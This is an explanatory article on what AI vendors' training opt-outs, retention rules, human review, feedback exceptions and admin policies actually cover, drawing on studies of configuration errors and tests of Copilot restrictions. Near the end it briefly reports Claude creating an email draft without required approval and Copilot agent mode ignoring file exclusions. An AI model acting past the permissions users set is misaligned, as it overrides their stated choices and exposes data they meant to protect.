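A training opt-out stops an AI vendor from using someone's conversations to build new models, with some exceptions. It is the usual control over what the vendor does with text after an assistant reads it, but it covers less than many people expect. The vendor may still store the conversations, check them for abuse and let staff read them. An audit log can show that the assistant read a payroll spreadsheet, but not what the vendor did with the text afterwards.

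Suppose the haulage company's payroll clerk uses a personal ChatGPT account at home to draft a reply to a driver who disputes his overtime pay. The company's contracts don't cover that account, so OpenAI's consumer terms apply. The clerk has turned off the training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

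### What continues after the switch is off

OpenAI will no longer train on the clerk's new conversations. The promise in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* does not cover older conversations, so OpenAI may already have trained a model on a chat from last spring. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, points out that the opt-out also leaves memories, connected apps, uploaded files and safety checks unchanged.

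The switch doesn't affect storage. The draft stays in the chat history until the clerk deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated the text from the account. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the history and out of training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

People may still read the draft. OpenAI says authorised staff and outside contractors may look at conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help with a support request or a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason, so the clerk's opt-out should keep the draft away from contractors working to improve the model, but not from someone looking into suspected abuse. Human review drew attention in September 2026, when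 Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media.

Vendors can also collect information about how people use a product. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a writing assistant. In the example, someone asks the assistant to polish an email to a manager about a raise. Before sending it, the person deletes a sentence about treatment costs and pauses for 42 seconds on the line about salary. The assistant can keep the draft, the record of the editing, and whatever it infers from the two. Each of these could be blocked separately, and the user still got the same polished email with all three blocked. The researchers built this software themselves, so the demonstration isn't evidence of what ChatGPT records. But OpenAI describes its switch in terms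 of the content of conversations, so the switch probably doesn't stop the collection of information about how people use the product.

Sharing has its own rules. OpenAI says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers, although it sends some content to service providers, including for data labelling and safety work. Separate controls govern ad personalisation. Kochar and colleagues note that advertisers can also send data to OpenAI by installing its script on their websites, which reports page views and purchases. A switch that governs conversations presumably does not affect those reports.

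Even to opt out of training alone, the clerk may need to change more than one setting. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own control, and so does Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The Codex setting, "Include environments", determines whether OpenAI can train on additional material from the user's programming environment. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor a request through OpenAI's privacy portal changes it. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, the opt-out applies only in that browser, so training may still be on in another browser on the same laptop.

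### Personal and business accounts

Most major chatbots train on personal conversations by default, according to Barrett's 2026 Scripps News report, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. They usually don't train on business customers' conversations by default.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in |
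| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user allows it; may also use chats flagged for safety review | No training by default |
| Google | May use Gemini chats to improve its AI while the Keep Activity setting is on | No training of models outside the customer's organisation without permission |
| Microsoft | Trains on Copilot chats unless the user opts out, with exemptions for some groups | No training of its foundation models on prompts, answers or company files |

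Opting out of training affects storage differently at each company. OpenAI lets users turn training off and keep their chat history. Under a 2025 change described in Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both the saved history and the use of chats to improve Gemini. With the setting on, Google deletes the record after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and with it off, Google still holds each conversation for 72 hours, according to Notebookcheck.

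An AI provider may still store a great deal of data from a business account that rules out training. Claude's Enterprise plan keeps conversations indefinitely unless the organisation sets a limit. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days for its Mythos-class models and any future models of similar capability. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this applies on every platform that offers those models but doesn't change the terms for consumer plans. The rule matters most to businesses that had arranged for shorter storage or none. If such a business switches to one of these models, Anthropic will store its prompts and outputs for 30 days, even if its contract and settings stay the same.

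An organisation can also opt back in, sometimes without its staff noticing. OpenAI's API, which companies use to build its models into their own software, has a test page called the Playground. An account owner can enable feedback there for all projects or only some. Any employee using the page can then click a thumbs-down button to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. Organisations with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their content, cannot enable this sharing.

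Employees often can't check these settings. In a work or school account, the administrator controls Gemini's activity settings, and Google warns that users may be unable to change, or even see, how long their chats are kept. Companies have good reasons for this control, since they may have to keep records for a set time. But it means the payroll clerk can find out more about storage in a personal Gemini account than in a work account.

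### Thirty products and 788 controls

Kochar and colleagues studied how widely companies offer such choices. They chose the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies, and added xAI and DeepSeek because many people use their chatbots. Four of the 22 companies had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. In October 2026, the researchers collected privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for each product. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved candidate pages, a second AI agent rechecked them, and the researchers reviewed every page.

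They found 788 settings and actions by which a user, administrator or developer could limit what a product does. The counts vary considerably by type of control:

| What someone might want to do | Products with a documented control |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Stop the product from keeping what they submit | 19 of 30 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Set how long the company keeps data | 16 of 30 |
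| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

The denominators differ because some controls don't make sense for every product. The 11 products without a training opt-out may not train on customers' data, since a vendor that never does so has little reason to offer a switch. This explanation fits a missing opt-out from human review less well, at least for the big chatbots, because OpenAI and Google both acknowledge that people may read some conversations.

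The sample is also small. The researchers' formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 44% to 77% of products for training opt-outs and 10% to 37% for human-review opt-outs. Even these ranges are only a rough guide, because the researchers picked the products from rankings of large and popular companies rather than at random.

The companies documented a default for 40% of the settings and actions. For opt-outs that require a request to the company, the share was 19%. Without a documented default, a reader can't tell whether doing nothing leaves them opted in or out. An administrator with dozens of settings to review would have to open each one in a live account to find its default.

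The study recorded "the controls companies document, not whether they work as described". Such an audit would have missed the Copilot fault with confidential emails, because Microsoft's documentation was correct but its software ignored the policy. The researchers viewed the pages from the United States and may also have missed controls that appear only in other countries, after login or in enterprise contracts. Their figures for business products are therefore probably the least complete.

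### Exceptions that a user can trigger

Kochar and colleagues also describe exceptions that apply even when a control works. Giving feedback is the easiest one to trigger. When someone gives feedback on Gemini, Google also receives their chats from the previous 24 hours and may use them to improve the product, even if Keep Activity is off. If the clerk asks about a driver's sick leave in the morning and rates a recipe from Gemini that evening, Google can receive the sick leave chat too.

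OpenAI's exception is narrower, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers only the conversation it belongs to, though it covers that whole conversation even if the clerk rated one harmless sentence at the end. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation when someone rates an answer, and its five-year storage period applies to feedback too.

Engineers can't learn much from a rating without seeing what the user asked, so vendors have a fair reason to collect some context. They can also explain how they may use the chat when a user clicks to give feedback. OpenAI's feedback form includes a notice that the company may use the current chat to train its models, which is much better than an explanation on a help page. Vendors could also let users send the rating without the text, or choose which part to include.

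Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services, such as Google Drive, from the material it may use for training. If Claude reads a payroll file through that connection, the file is excluded, but if a clerk copies ten salaries from it into the chat, Anthropic may train on them if the clerk's settings allow it. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even when the main setting allows training.

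### Exceptions for safety and security

Vendors keep some data to detect abuse, whatever the user has chosen. Google stores all Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose, according to Kochar and colleagues. Vendors also keep temporary or incognito chats for a limited time. Perplexity, an AI search company, keeps incognito threads for 24 hours, Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days.

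Vendors have a strong reason to store some requests. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look innocent, and a vendor that deletes each one immediately can't compare them. How long vendors need to keep requests is less clear. The periods above range from one day to almost eight weeks, although they cover different products with different risks.

Safety exceptions can also allow training on conversations despite an opt-out. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* allows the company to use conversations it flags for safety review to improve how it detects violations of its rules, even if the user has not agreed to training. OpenAI has a similar exception for Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes for people who do more sensitive work. To strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, OpenAI may use content from Daybreak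 sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even with the training switch off. The switch still applies to the rest of the person's activity. A security researcher might therefore have the least control over conversations about unrepaired flaws, which are probably the ones they most want to protect.

Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before its own staff or outside contractors review it. This partly protects the user's identity, but according to Notebookcheck, it is also why deleting the original chat does not remove the reviewed copy. If the clerk's chat names the driver and describes the dispute, the text may identify both people even with no account attached.

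### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a vendor's deletion promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper and other publishers wanted the output as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

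After the order, when most users deleted a chat, it disappeared from their history, but OpenAI had to keep a copy beyond its normal 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans (Team is now called Business), as well as API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June.

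In October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted data as of 26 September. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule but still had to keep the data it had already saved. The litigation later affected conversations that users had not deleted. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

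The clerk's training switch made no difference because the order concerned storage. The order did not affect customers with Zero Data Retention because OpenAI had no stored copies of their content to preserve. An organisation worried about future lawsuits therefore gains more from limiting storage than from opting out of training.

Users were unlikely to learn about the order from the settings page. In June 2026, OpenAI still had a note at the top of its help page on training, warning that "recent legal developments" might affect retention for certain services. The note linked to a blog post for details and was gone by August. OpenAI's current terms keep the general exception for legal reasons, so another court could require the same thing.

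### Did ChatGPT's training switch turn itself back on?

On 9 and 10 September 2026, people on the technology forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training setting had changed without any action on their part. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected some of the claims. The person who started the discussion said they had turned the setting off, noted when, and later found it on again. Another said they had turned it off a week earlier. A third blamed the change on renewing a subscription and updating the app. Others, several of them in the European Union, said their setting had stayed off for months or years.

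An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion that the company takes "a great deal of painstaking care to respect people's privacy", but did not explain the reports. The same week, the developer Edoardo Contente suggested that OpenAI might still train on the data of people who had used the switch but had not filed a request in its privacy portal. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that either the switch or a request was enough. OpenAI's documentation supports Sottiaux on that point, but it doesn't settle whether the switch stays off.

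The claims are weak evidence of a fault. They come from people who chose to comment, and people whose switch had stayed off had less reason to do so. Someone can easily misremember a setting, or change it in one account and check it in another. OpenAI's design could also explain some of the claims. A person who turned training off while signed out would not find that choice in another browser, and someone who confused the ChatGPT switch with the separate controls for voice or Codex might think that a single setting had changed.

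A real fault is still possible, because software can lose a saved value when a subscription lapses or an update moves the setting. One of the reports fits that pattern. The AI Downside, an anonymous website critical of AI, found no evidence that OpenAI had done this on purpose. No one showed that OpenAI had trained on an opted-out user's conversation, either. Showing that would require different evidence, such as statistical tests of what a model has learned.

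OpenAI could probably check the claims, because a setting that applies across web and mobile devices must be stored on its servers, perhaps with a record of changes. Users with personal accounts have no such record and must rely on memory or dated screenshots, whereas a company can search an audit log to find out who changed a setting. A history of changes next to the switch would settle most of these disputes, and an email whenever training comes back on would alert people who never check the setting.

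### Google-Extended and the AI in Google Search

Websites can also refuse AI training, but the way Google divides its products limits what that refusal covers. A website can use a file called robots.txt to specify what crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may take. In 2023, Google introduced a signal for this file called Google-Extended. A newspaper can add it to refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on the newspaper's pages.

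Google-Extended is a signal that only restricts what Google may do with pages after collecting them. It has no separate crawler, so Google's ordinary crawler still collects the pages for Search. Google designed it this way so publishers could refuse Gemini without losing their place in search results. But Google counted AI Overviews, the summaries that Los Angeles schools later blocked, as part of Search, so Google-Extended did not apply to them.

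In May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search. When a government lawyer asked, he agreed that Google's search division could train AI for use in search on material that publishers had withheld from AI training. Publishers could restrict the AI summaries in search results with the controls that limit search previews, but those controls also shortened or removed the text under their ordinary search results, which many publishers depend on for visitors.

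Since then, regulators have pressed for a control that separates the two. In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews, and Google said it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of Search's generative AI features. Many publishers had assumed that Google-Extended already did this.

### What users know and what they would pay for

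Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used them. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Zou also counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, such as temporary chats and deleting history. After adjusting for age, income and other factors, people who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more measures on average. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that people lack information more than interest. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish that knowing the policy leads people to use more measures, because someone who opens the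 settings to delete a chat may learn about the policy there.

The survey also estimated how much people would pay for different protections. Each person made six choices between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in monthly price, human review, training and sponsored answers. Zou estimated how strongly each feature affected the choices and divided that by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. On this measure, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding human review was worth $15.24 and avoiding training $4.35.

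Respondents chose between hypothetical plans, and they may pay less when spending their own money. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited the sample through an online panel and weighted it to resemble American AI users. The order of the three protections is more informative than the exact prices. People cared most about keeping humans from reading their chats, yet Kochar and colleagues found an opt-out from human review in only 6 of 30 products. A training opt-out partly addresses this concern if it also removes a reason for staff to read chats, as it does at OpenAI, but it doesn't make a conversation private.

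### Finding the form

Even people who know what they want to opt out of may struggle to do so. In *Good Luck Opting Out*, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) examined the opt-out processes of 38 companies, including data brokers, social networks, dating apps and AI developers, for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group. The study covered opt-outs from the sale and sharing of personal data, which US state laws require companies to offer in many cases, rather than opt-outs from AI training. It is still useful here because several of the companies design both kinds of control.

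The two researchers went through each process separately, using a clean browser session, and stopped just before submitting the request. At least 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not clearly link to the opt-out from their home page. At least 15 required several forms for a full opt-out, and at least 14 did not clearly explain the limits of what they offered. Either 11 or 12 (the study gives both figures) required people to log in or pay first, so a person without an account might have to hand over more data to opt out.

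Small design details could also mislead users. The dating app Bumble had a switch for "Do not sell or share my personal information" that was off by default, so the company could share the data. But the page showed "OFF" in grey and "ON (Do Not Sell)" in black on white, so a hurried user could easily conclude that they had already opted out.

Some of the criticism of OpenAI depends on whether the company sells data. Kraczon and Sherman could not find instructions for opting out of sale and sharing without logging in. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not sell user data, according to SOFX's *Defense contractors named in EPIC audit of 38 firms*. If that is true, the lack of a form for refusing sales matters less, but OpenAI could have said so plainly where people look for the form.

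OpenAI offers a form for removing personal information from ChatGPT's answers. Kraczon and Sherman also object that the company doesn't explain plainly that it may already have collected the same information from the web for training and will not remove it from its systems. The clerk's switch covers only what the clerk types. If the driver in the overtime dispute once posted about his job on a public forum and OpenAI had already collected the post, neither the clerk's opt-out nor one of his own would affect that copy.

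## Is the administrator or the software at fault?

When a restriction fails, the vendor can often point to a help page that described the limit, and the administrator can point to a control panel that showed the right value. Server software led to the same argument long before AI assistants did. Between 2011 and 2016, the computer scientists Yuanyuan Zhou and Shankar Pasupathy worked with different colleagues on four studies of it. The studies share authors and some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be.

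### Mistakes made of valid settings

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers and 237 from four open-source products, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Depending on the product, 70.0% to 85.5% were mistakes in individual settings. The rest involved incompatible software or the way administrators had put components together.

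Between 38.1% and 53.7% of the mistakes in individual settings broke a clear rule, such as a required format, so an automatic checker could have caught them. In the rest, roughly half, the value was valid but wrong for the purpose. In 12.2% to 29.7%, two or more values conflicted. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of misconfigurations involved settings outside the affected product, some on a different machine.

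AI control panels consist mostly of switches and lists, which make it hard to enter an invalid value. Exceptions include the box where administrators type the paths Copilot should ignore, since a misspelt path presumably matches no file. But mistakes today probably involve valid values even more often than they did in 2011.

GitHub's rule for conflicting policies can produce such a gap. Suppose the haulage company's GitHub enterprise contains two organisations, one for payroll software and one for route planning, and the enterprise owner lets each set its own Copilot policies. The payroll administrator disables agent mode in code editors because it can read excluded files, but the route-planning administrator enables it. One programmer works on both projects and has a Copilot licence through each organisation.

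For most features, GitHub applies the least restrictive policy among the organisations that gave the user a licence. If one of them enables agent mode, the user has it everywhere. The programmer can therefore run an agent on the payroll code even though the payroll organisation's policy is still "disabled". A colleague whose only licence comes from the payroll organisation is still blocked, so if the administrator tests the policy with that colleague's account, it will appear to work.

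A few features follow the most restrictive organisation instead, so the result depends on the feature:

| Copilot feature | Payroll's choice | Route planning's choice | Result for the shared programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mode in editors | Disabled | Enabled | Enabled for both |
| Copilot CLI | Disabled | Enabled | Enabled for both |
| Suggestions that match public code | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked for both |
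| Semantic indexing of code stored outside GitHub | Not configured | Enabled | Disabled for both |

In every row, one organisation gets a result it did not choose. GitHub applies the stricter rule to the features it considers most sensitive, such as access to Copilot's usage metrics, and the looser rule to agent mode, web search and connections to outside tools. A company that worries more about salaries than usage statistics might well have done the reverse.

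The rule also reverses if the two licences come from separate enterprises, in which case the most restrictive policy usually applies. An administrator who learned the rule in one arrangement could easily get it wrong in the other.

GitHub's software works as documented, and each administrator chose a sensible value. The payroll administrator wrongly assumed that the policy covered everyone who works on payroll code, when it depends on who holds which licences. The enterprise owner can fix this by disabling agent mode for the whole enterprise, but then the route planners lose it. Alternatively, the company could license the programmer through the payroll organisation only, but the programmer would then lose agent mode for route-planning work. Neither remedy preserves both administrators' choices, so someone has to decide which choice takes priority.

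### When software changes or ignores a setting

*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) argues that developers take configuration errors too lightly because they see them as the user's fault. To find out how software handles such errors, Xu and colleagues built SPEX, a tool that infers the rules a program's settings must follow from its source code. For example, a number may have to be between 4 and 255, or one setting may work only when another is on.

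A companion tool then broke the rules on purpose by putting a bad value into the configuration, starting the program and running the program's own tests. The researchers counted a bad reaction whenever the program failed a test, or changed or ignored the value, without identifying the faulty setting. They found 743 bad reactions in one commercial storage system and six open-source servers.

| What the software did | Cases | Confirmed or fixed by developers |
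|---|---|---|
| Crashed or hung | 26 | 21 |
| Shut down without identifying the setting | 35 | 9 |
| Failed a test without identifying the setting | 83 | 13 |
| Silently changed the setting | 378 | 317 |
| Silently ignored the setting | 221 | 4 |

About 81% of the bad reactions were silent. Squid, a program that relays web traffic, turned certain features on only if the administrator typed "on". It treated "yes" and "enable" as "off", without warning. OpenLDAP, a directory server, silently changed a value of 300 to 255, and its manual didn't mention the limit. The PostgreSQL database ignored the `commit_siblings` setting whenever `fsync` was off.

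The counts show that a program can pass all its tests while running with a different value from the one in its configuration file. The researchers created these errors themselves, so the counts don't measure how often administrators make them.

Developers accepted most of the reports about changed settings but almost none about ignored ones. Squid's developers account for 173 of the 317 accepted cases, so one cooperative team strongly affected the total, and some of the other reports were still under investigation. The difference may also be justified, because ignoring a setting can be correct when it depends on a feature that is off, and administrators would learn to skip warnings if a program issued one for every inactive setting. But an administrator can't tell whether the developer meant the setting to be ignored or forgot about it.

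Some developers rejected the reports. One replied that the manual already covered the point "near the top", but manuals can be very long, and MySQL's had 4,502 pages at the time. Another wrote, "Most users never adjust these values. Those who do, read the code." A third thought that anyone who didn't work carefully shouldn't be running a server.

AI vendors also defend themselves by pointing to their help pages, but their customers can't check the code instead, because it runs on the vendor's servers. An omission from a help page is therefore more serious than it was for PostgreSQL or Squid.

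The study's best argument is that fixing the software takes less effort than leaving administrators to cope with it. Xu and colleagues calculated that 97 code changes would fix all 364 confirmed cases. People who know the code would have to make each change only once, whereas without it every administrator has to discover the problem separately.

They also reviewed past configuration problems in four of the products and estimated that their tools could have prevented 24% to 38% of them. In another 18% to 38%, the settings broke none of the software's rules but did not do what the user wanted. A checker that looks for broken rules can't find these problems, and the payroll organisation's agent policy is a problem of this kind.

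### Unused settings and hidden errors

Administrators choose badly partly because they have so many settings to choose from. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined the settings of many thousands of customers of a commercial storage system, along with 168 Apache and 260 MySQL configurations that users had posted online. Only 6.1% to 16.7% of the settings, depending on the product, had been changed by more than half of the users. Of the storage system's 412 settings, 54.1% had been changed by fewer than 1% of customers.

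Developers often add a setting because they can't decide on a value themselves. In one discussion about Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, a developer unsure of the right choice asked, "how about making it configurable?" Researchers found no sign that anyone had ever used the resulting setting. Hadoop's MapReduce component grew from 17 settings in April 2006 to 173 in October 2013.

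Unused settings can cause problems even though they all have defaults. In the researchers' study of 620 user-reported problems, 17.3% to 48.5% were about difficulty finding or choosing the right setting. Among the errors with enough detail to judge, 17.5% to 53.3% occurred because someone had kept a default that didn't suit their system. For the storage system, this caused 94 of 207 errors. In one Hadoop case, the default put a company's data in a folder for temporary files, and the data disappeared when the machines restarted.

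When a default setting causes an error, the vendor is at least partly responsible. The administrator failed to change the setting, but the vendor chose it and knew much more about what it did. The same applies to AI features that are on by default, such as Gmail's summaries.

The researchers' remedy, hiding or removing little-used settings, applies less well to AI systems. They estimated that the storage company could hide or remove 51.9% of its settings and affect fewer than 1% of customers, although they couldn't show that having fewer settings would reduce errors. The number of customers who use a restriction is a poor guide to whether it should be kept. Few companies may need to keep an assistant away from payroll files, but those that do can't manage without the setting.

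An error can also stay hidden because the software doesn't use the setting until much later. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) calls these latent errors. In one case, an administrator gave Squid the wrong location for a helper program that it needed only when starting a new log file. Squid ran normally for days, then overloaded the processor for more than seven hours, and finding the cause took 48 hours. At one large storage company, latent errors made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones.

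The researchers inspected 182 settings that control backups, failure handling and similar functions in six products. The software did not adequately check 37 of them (20.3%) at startup. The researchers picked these functions because latent errors are likely there, so the figure shouldn't be applied to settings in general. They also built a tool, PCHECK, that runs when the program starts. It tries out each setting as the program would later use it, without changing anything, and reports any error that results. PCHECK caught more than 75% of 58 real latent errors.

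A rule that blocks payroll files also has no effect until someone asks the assistant about wages. A bad backup setting eventually causes a failure that people notice, and PCHECK relies on this by looking for the error that the later code would produce. But if an assistant overlooks the payroll rule, the code runs without an error and the clerk gets a helpful answer. Rehearsing the request is still a good idea, but someone has to specify in advance that the assistant should refuse.

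### Comparing intentions with effects

Privacy researchers have a method for dealing with this problem. In *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin (2012) first asked people what they wanted to share, then checked what others could see. In late 2010 they recruited 65 Columbia University students who used Facebook. For each of 12 kinds of information, such as family, religion and alcohol, students said whether they wanted to show it to each of four groups (friends, friends of friends, members of Columbia's network, and strangers) or didn't care. This gave 48 stated intentions per student.

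The researchers' software then searched the text of each student's real posts for keywords that suggested one of the 12 topics. Four test profiles, one for each audience, showed which posts each audience could open. The students looked at every apparent mismatch and decided whether it was real, because a keyword can be misleading and someone who generally hides stories about drinking may not mind others seeing a particular one.

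All 65 students confirmed at least one mismatch, and together they confirmed 1,191, about 18 per student. In 778 cases, an audience could see something the student wanted to hide, and in the other 413 the settings hid something the student wanted to share. Earlier in the study, 95% of the students had said their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

The average of 18 mismatches is more informative than the fact that every student had at least one, because one is easy to reach with 48 intentions and years of posts. The students were volunteers from a single university, and Facebook has changed a lot since the study. They planned to do nothing about 76% of the mismatches, which suggests that many were minor, although some students may have thought that fixing them was too much trouble. Madejski and colleagues mention a 2011 study by Liu and others that found a similar result for photos,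 63% of which had settings that differed from what their owners wanted.

Madejski and colleagues suspect from their results that Facebook's basic approach, in which users set permissions for each type of item by hand, can't be fixed. Their study shows that ordinary, motivated people couldn't use it reliably. But it didn't test another design, so it can't show that one would have worked better.

The method suits AI controls because it separates the organisation's intention, the saved value and the effect. A control panel shows only the saved value. Suppose the haulage company wants no AI system to read payroll files, and a test shows that the assistant in the phone app can summarise one. The company knows that something is wrong before it knows whose fault it is, and it can then work backwards:

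- If the saved value doesn't match the intention, someone at the company made a mistake or left a default in place.
- If the saved value matches and the vendor's documentation describes an exception for the phone app, the company has found a scope gap or a carve-out.
- If the saved value matches and the documentation promises that the rule covers the app, the vendor's software is probably at fault.

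The company should also check settings outside the one it is testing. In the payroll organisation, for example, the saved value of the agent policy matches what was intended, and the gap comes from another organisation's policy and a general rule about licences.

Intentions are harder to establish in a company than they were among the students, who could each state their own. The lawyer, the payroll manager and the administrator may want different things, and the person who chose the setting may have left. The system's behavior is also harder to check, because an AI assistant may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, whereas a Facebook profile either could or could not open a post.

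Sometimes no available setting does what the administrator intends. Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011), in *Oops, I Did it Again*, gave Facebook users realistic tasks that the site's privacy settings could not accomplish, and examined whether they noticed. Similarly, the Los Angeles schools wanted Google Search without AI summaries, but Google offered no switch for it. Calling that a configuration error makes little sense, since every possible configuration would have been wrong.

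### How much applies to AI controls?

Misconfiguration persisted after these studies. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by the software security non-profit OWASP, places security misconfiguration second, up from fifth in 2021. Companies contributed test data on more than 2.8 million applications, and 3.00% of those tested had at least one of the 16 weaknesses in this category. OWASP finds the rise unsurprising because configuration determines more and more of what software does.

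OWASP's ranking reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness and how much damage it does, as well as how common it is, so cryptographic failures rank fourth even though they affected more applications (3.80%). OWASP acknowledges that the data mostly covers what automated tests can find. Such a test can find a server that still has its default password, but it can't detect that a company meant to keep an assistant out of a folder. The ranking therefore supports the general point that configuration matters, but it is little evidence of how often AI restrictions fail.

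Some more direct evidence comes from tests of AI agents. Michael and Roesner had required approval, but Claude created an email draft without it. For the user, this was much like Squid reading "yes" as "off", because the product replaced the stated choice with its own interpretation. But Michael and Roesner tested only five agents and mainly studied permissions for individual users, so their work can't provide rates like those from the server studies.

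Most of the server research studies settings that are wrong in some way, or software that handles them badly. Some later work studies settings that look correct. In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration*, Hu, Huang and Huang (2020) looked for valid values that make a system unexpectedly slow, which even careful administrators can miss. *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis* comes closer to a scope gap, because it covers settings that are in the configuration file but do not affect what the program does, usually without any error message. Its tool, ConfigX, looks for these settings by analysing how settings and code interact.

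An administrator can often make an ineffective setting work by changing another setting. With Copilot's agent mode, however, no settings change would have made the exclusion of the `.env` file apply to the agent. The administrator could turn agent mode off, but only after learning that the exclusion didn't apply to it.

Tools like SPEX wouldn't have helped the customer much either. They need the source code, which only the vendor has, and they look for values that break a rule in that code. If a new feature has no code that reads the setting, the tools have no rule to check values against. A vendor could use a similar analysis to list every way its product can open a file and confirm that each one checks the exclusions. GitHub's table of policies and surfaces records the outcome of that kind of check, but customers have to find and read it.

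The argument about effort applies even more strongly to Copilot. A PostgreSQL administrator decided when to install a new version and could read the release notes first. A Copilot customer may get a new feature without deciding to, and at that moment only the vendor knows both that the customer has an exclusion and that the feature doesn't follow it. Xu and colleagues expected software to identify the setting that caused a problem. By the same standard, agent mode should have warned anyone who opened it in a project with exclusions. GitHub could probably have added this warning, since its editor extension already fetched the exclusion rules for ordinary chat.

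That doesn't excuse every administrator. GitHub documents its rule for conflicting policies, the rule applies from the day an organisation saves its choice, and the enterprise owner can find out who holds two licences. An administrator who relies on a policy to protect payroll code can reasonably be expected to look this up. The administrator is much less at fault when the limit appeared after the setting was in place, and not at fault when the software doesn't work as documented, as happened with Copilot and the confidential emails.

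## How can an organisation test that a setting works?

An administrator can test a restriction by planting invented information that the restriction should block, then asking the assistant for it, first with the restriction off and then with it on. The assistant should find the information only in the first round. Without that round, a failed search may mean only that the assistant never looked in the right place.

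### Cryptocurrency in Iceland and Project Bunny

Tony Redmond ran a test of this kind in March 2025, while Microsoft was previewing its DLP policy for Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) describes the test. Redmond picked a subject his tenant was unlikely to hold any files about, the regulation of cryptocurrency in Iceland. He had Copilot write three documents on it and added a reference to a regulation that doesn't exist. The documents had labels the policy didn't cover, and Copilot Chat found all three. Redmond then gave two of them labels the policy did cover and repeated the search, and Copilot found only the third.

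Copilot could still find the third document, so the search was working and the new labels were probably why the other two had disappeared. Redmond changed the labels rather than the policy, so he never had to expose a real confidential file. He wrote that he didn't "pretend this to be a full test", but the preview produced no audit records, so he had no other way to check.

He ran his second test after a fault in early 2026 let Copilot summarise confidential emails. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, he sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because the email was sensitive.

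That reply shows that Copilot's search had reached the email. But Redmond doesn't describe a test with the restriction off, so his test can't fully separate the policy's effect from the model withholding information because of the label. Microsoft had also already applied its fix to his tenant, so the result couldn't show whether the policy had failed there in January.

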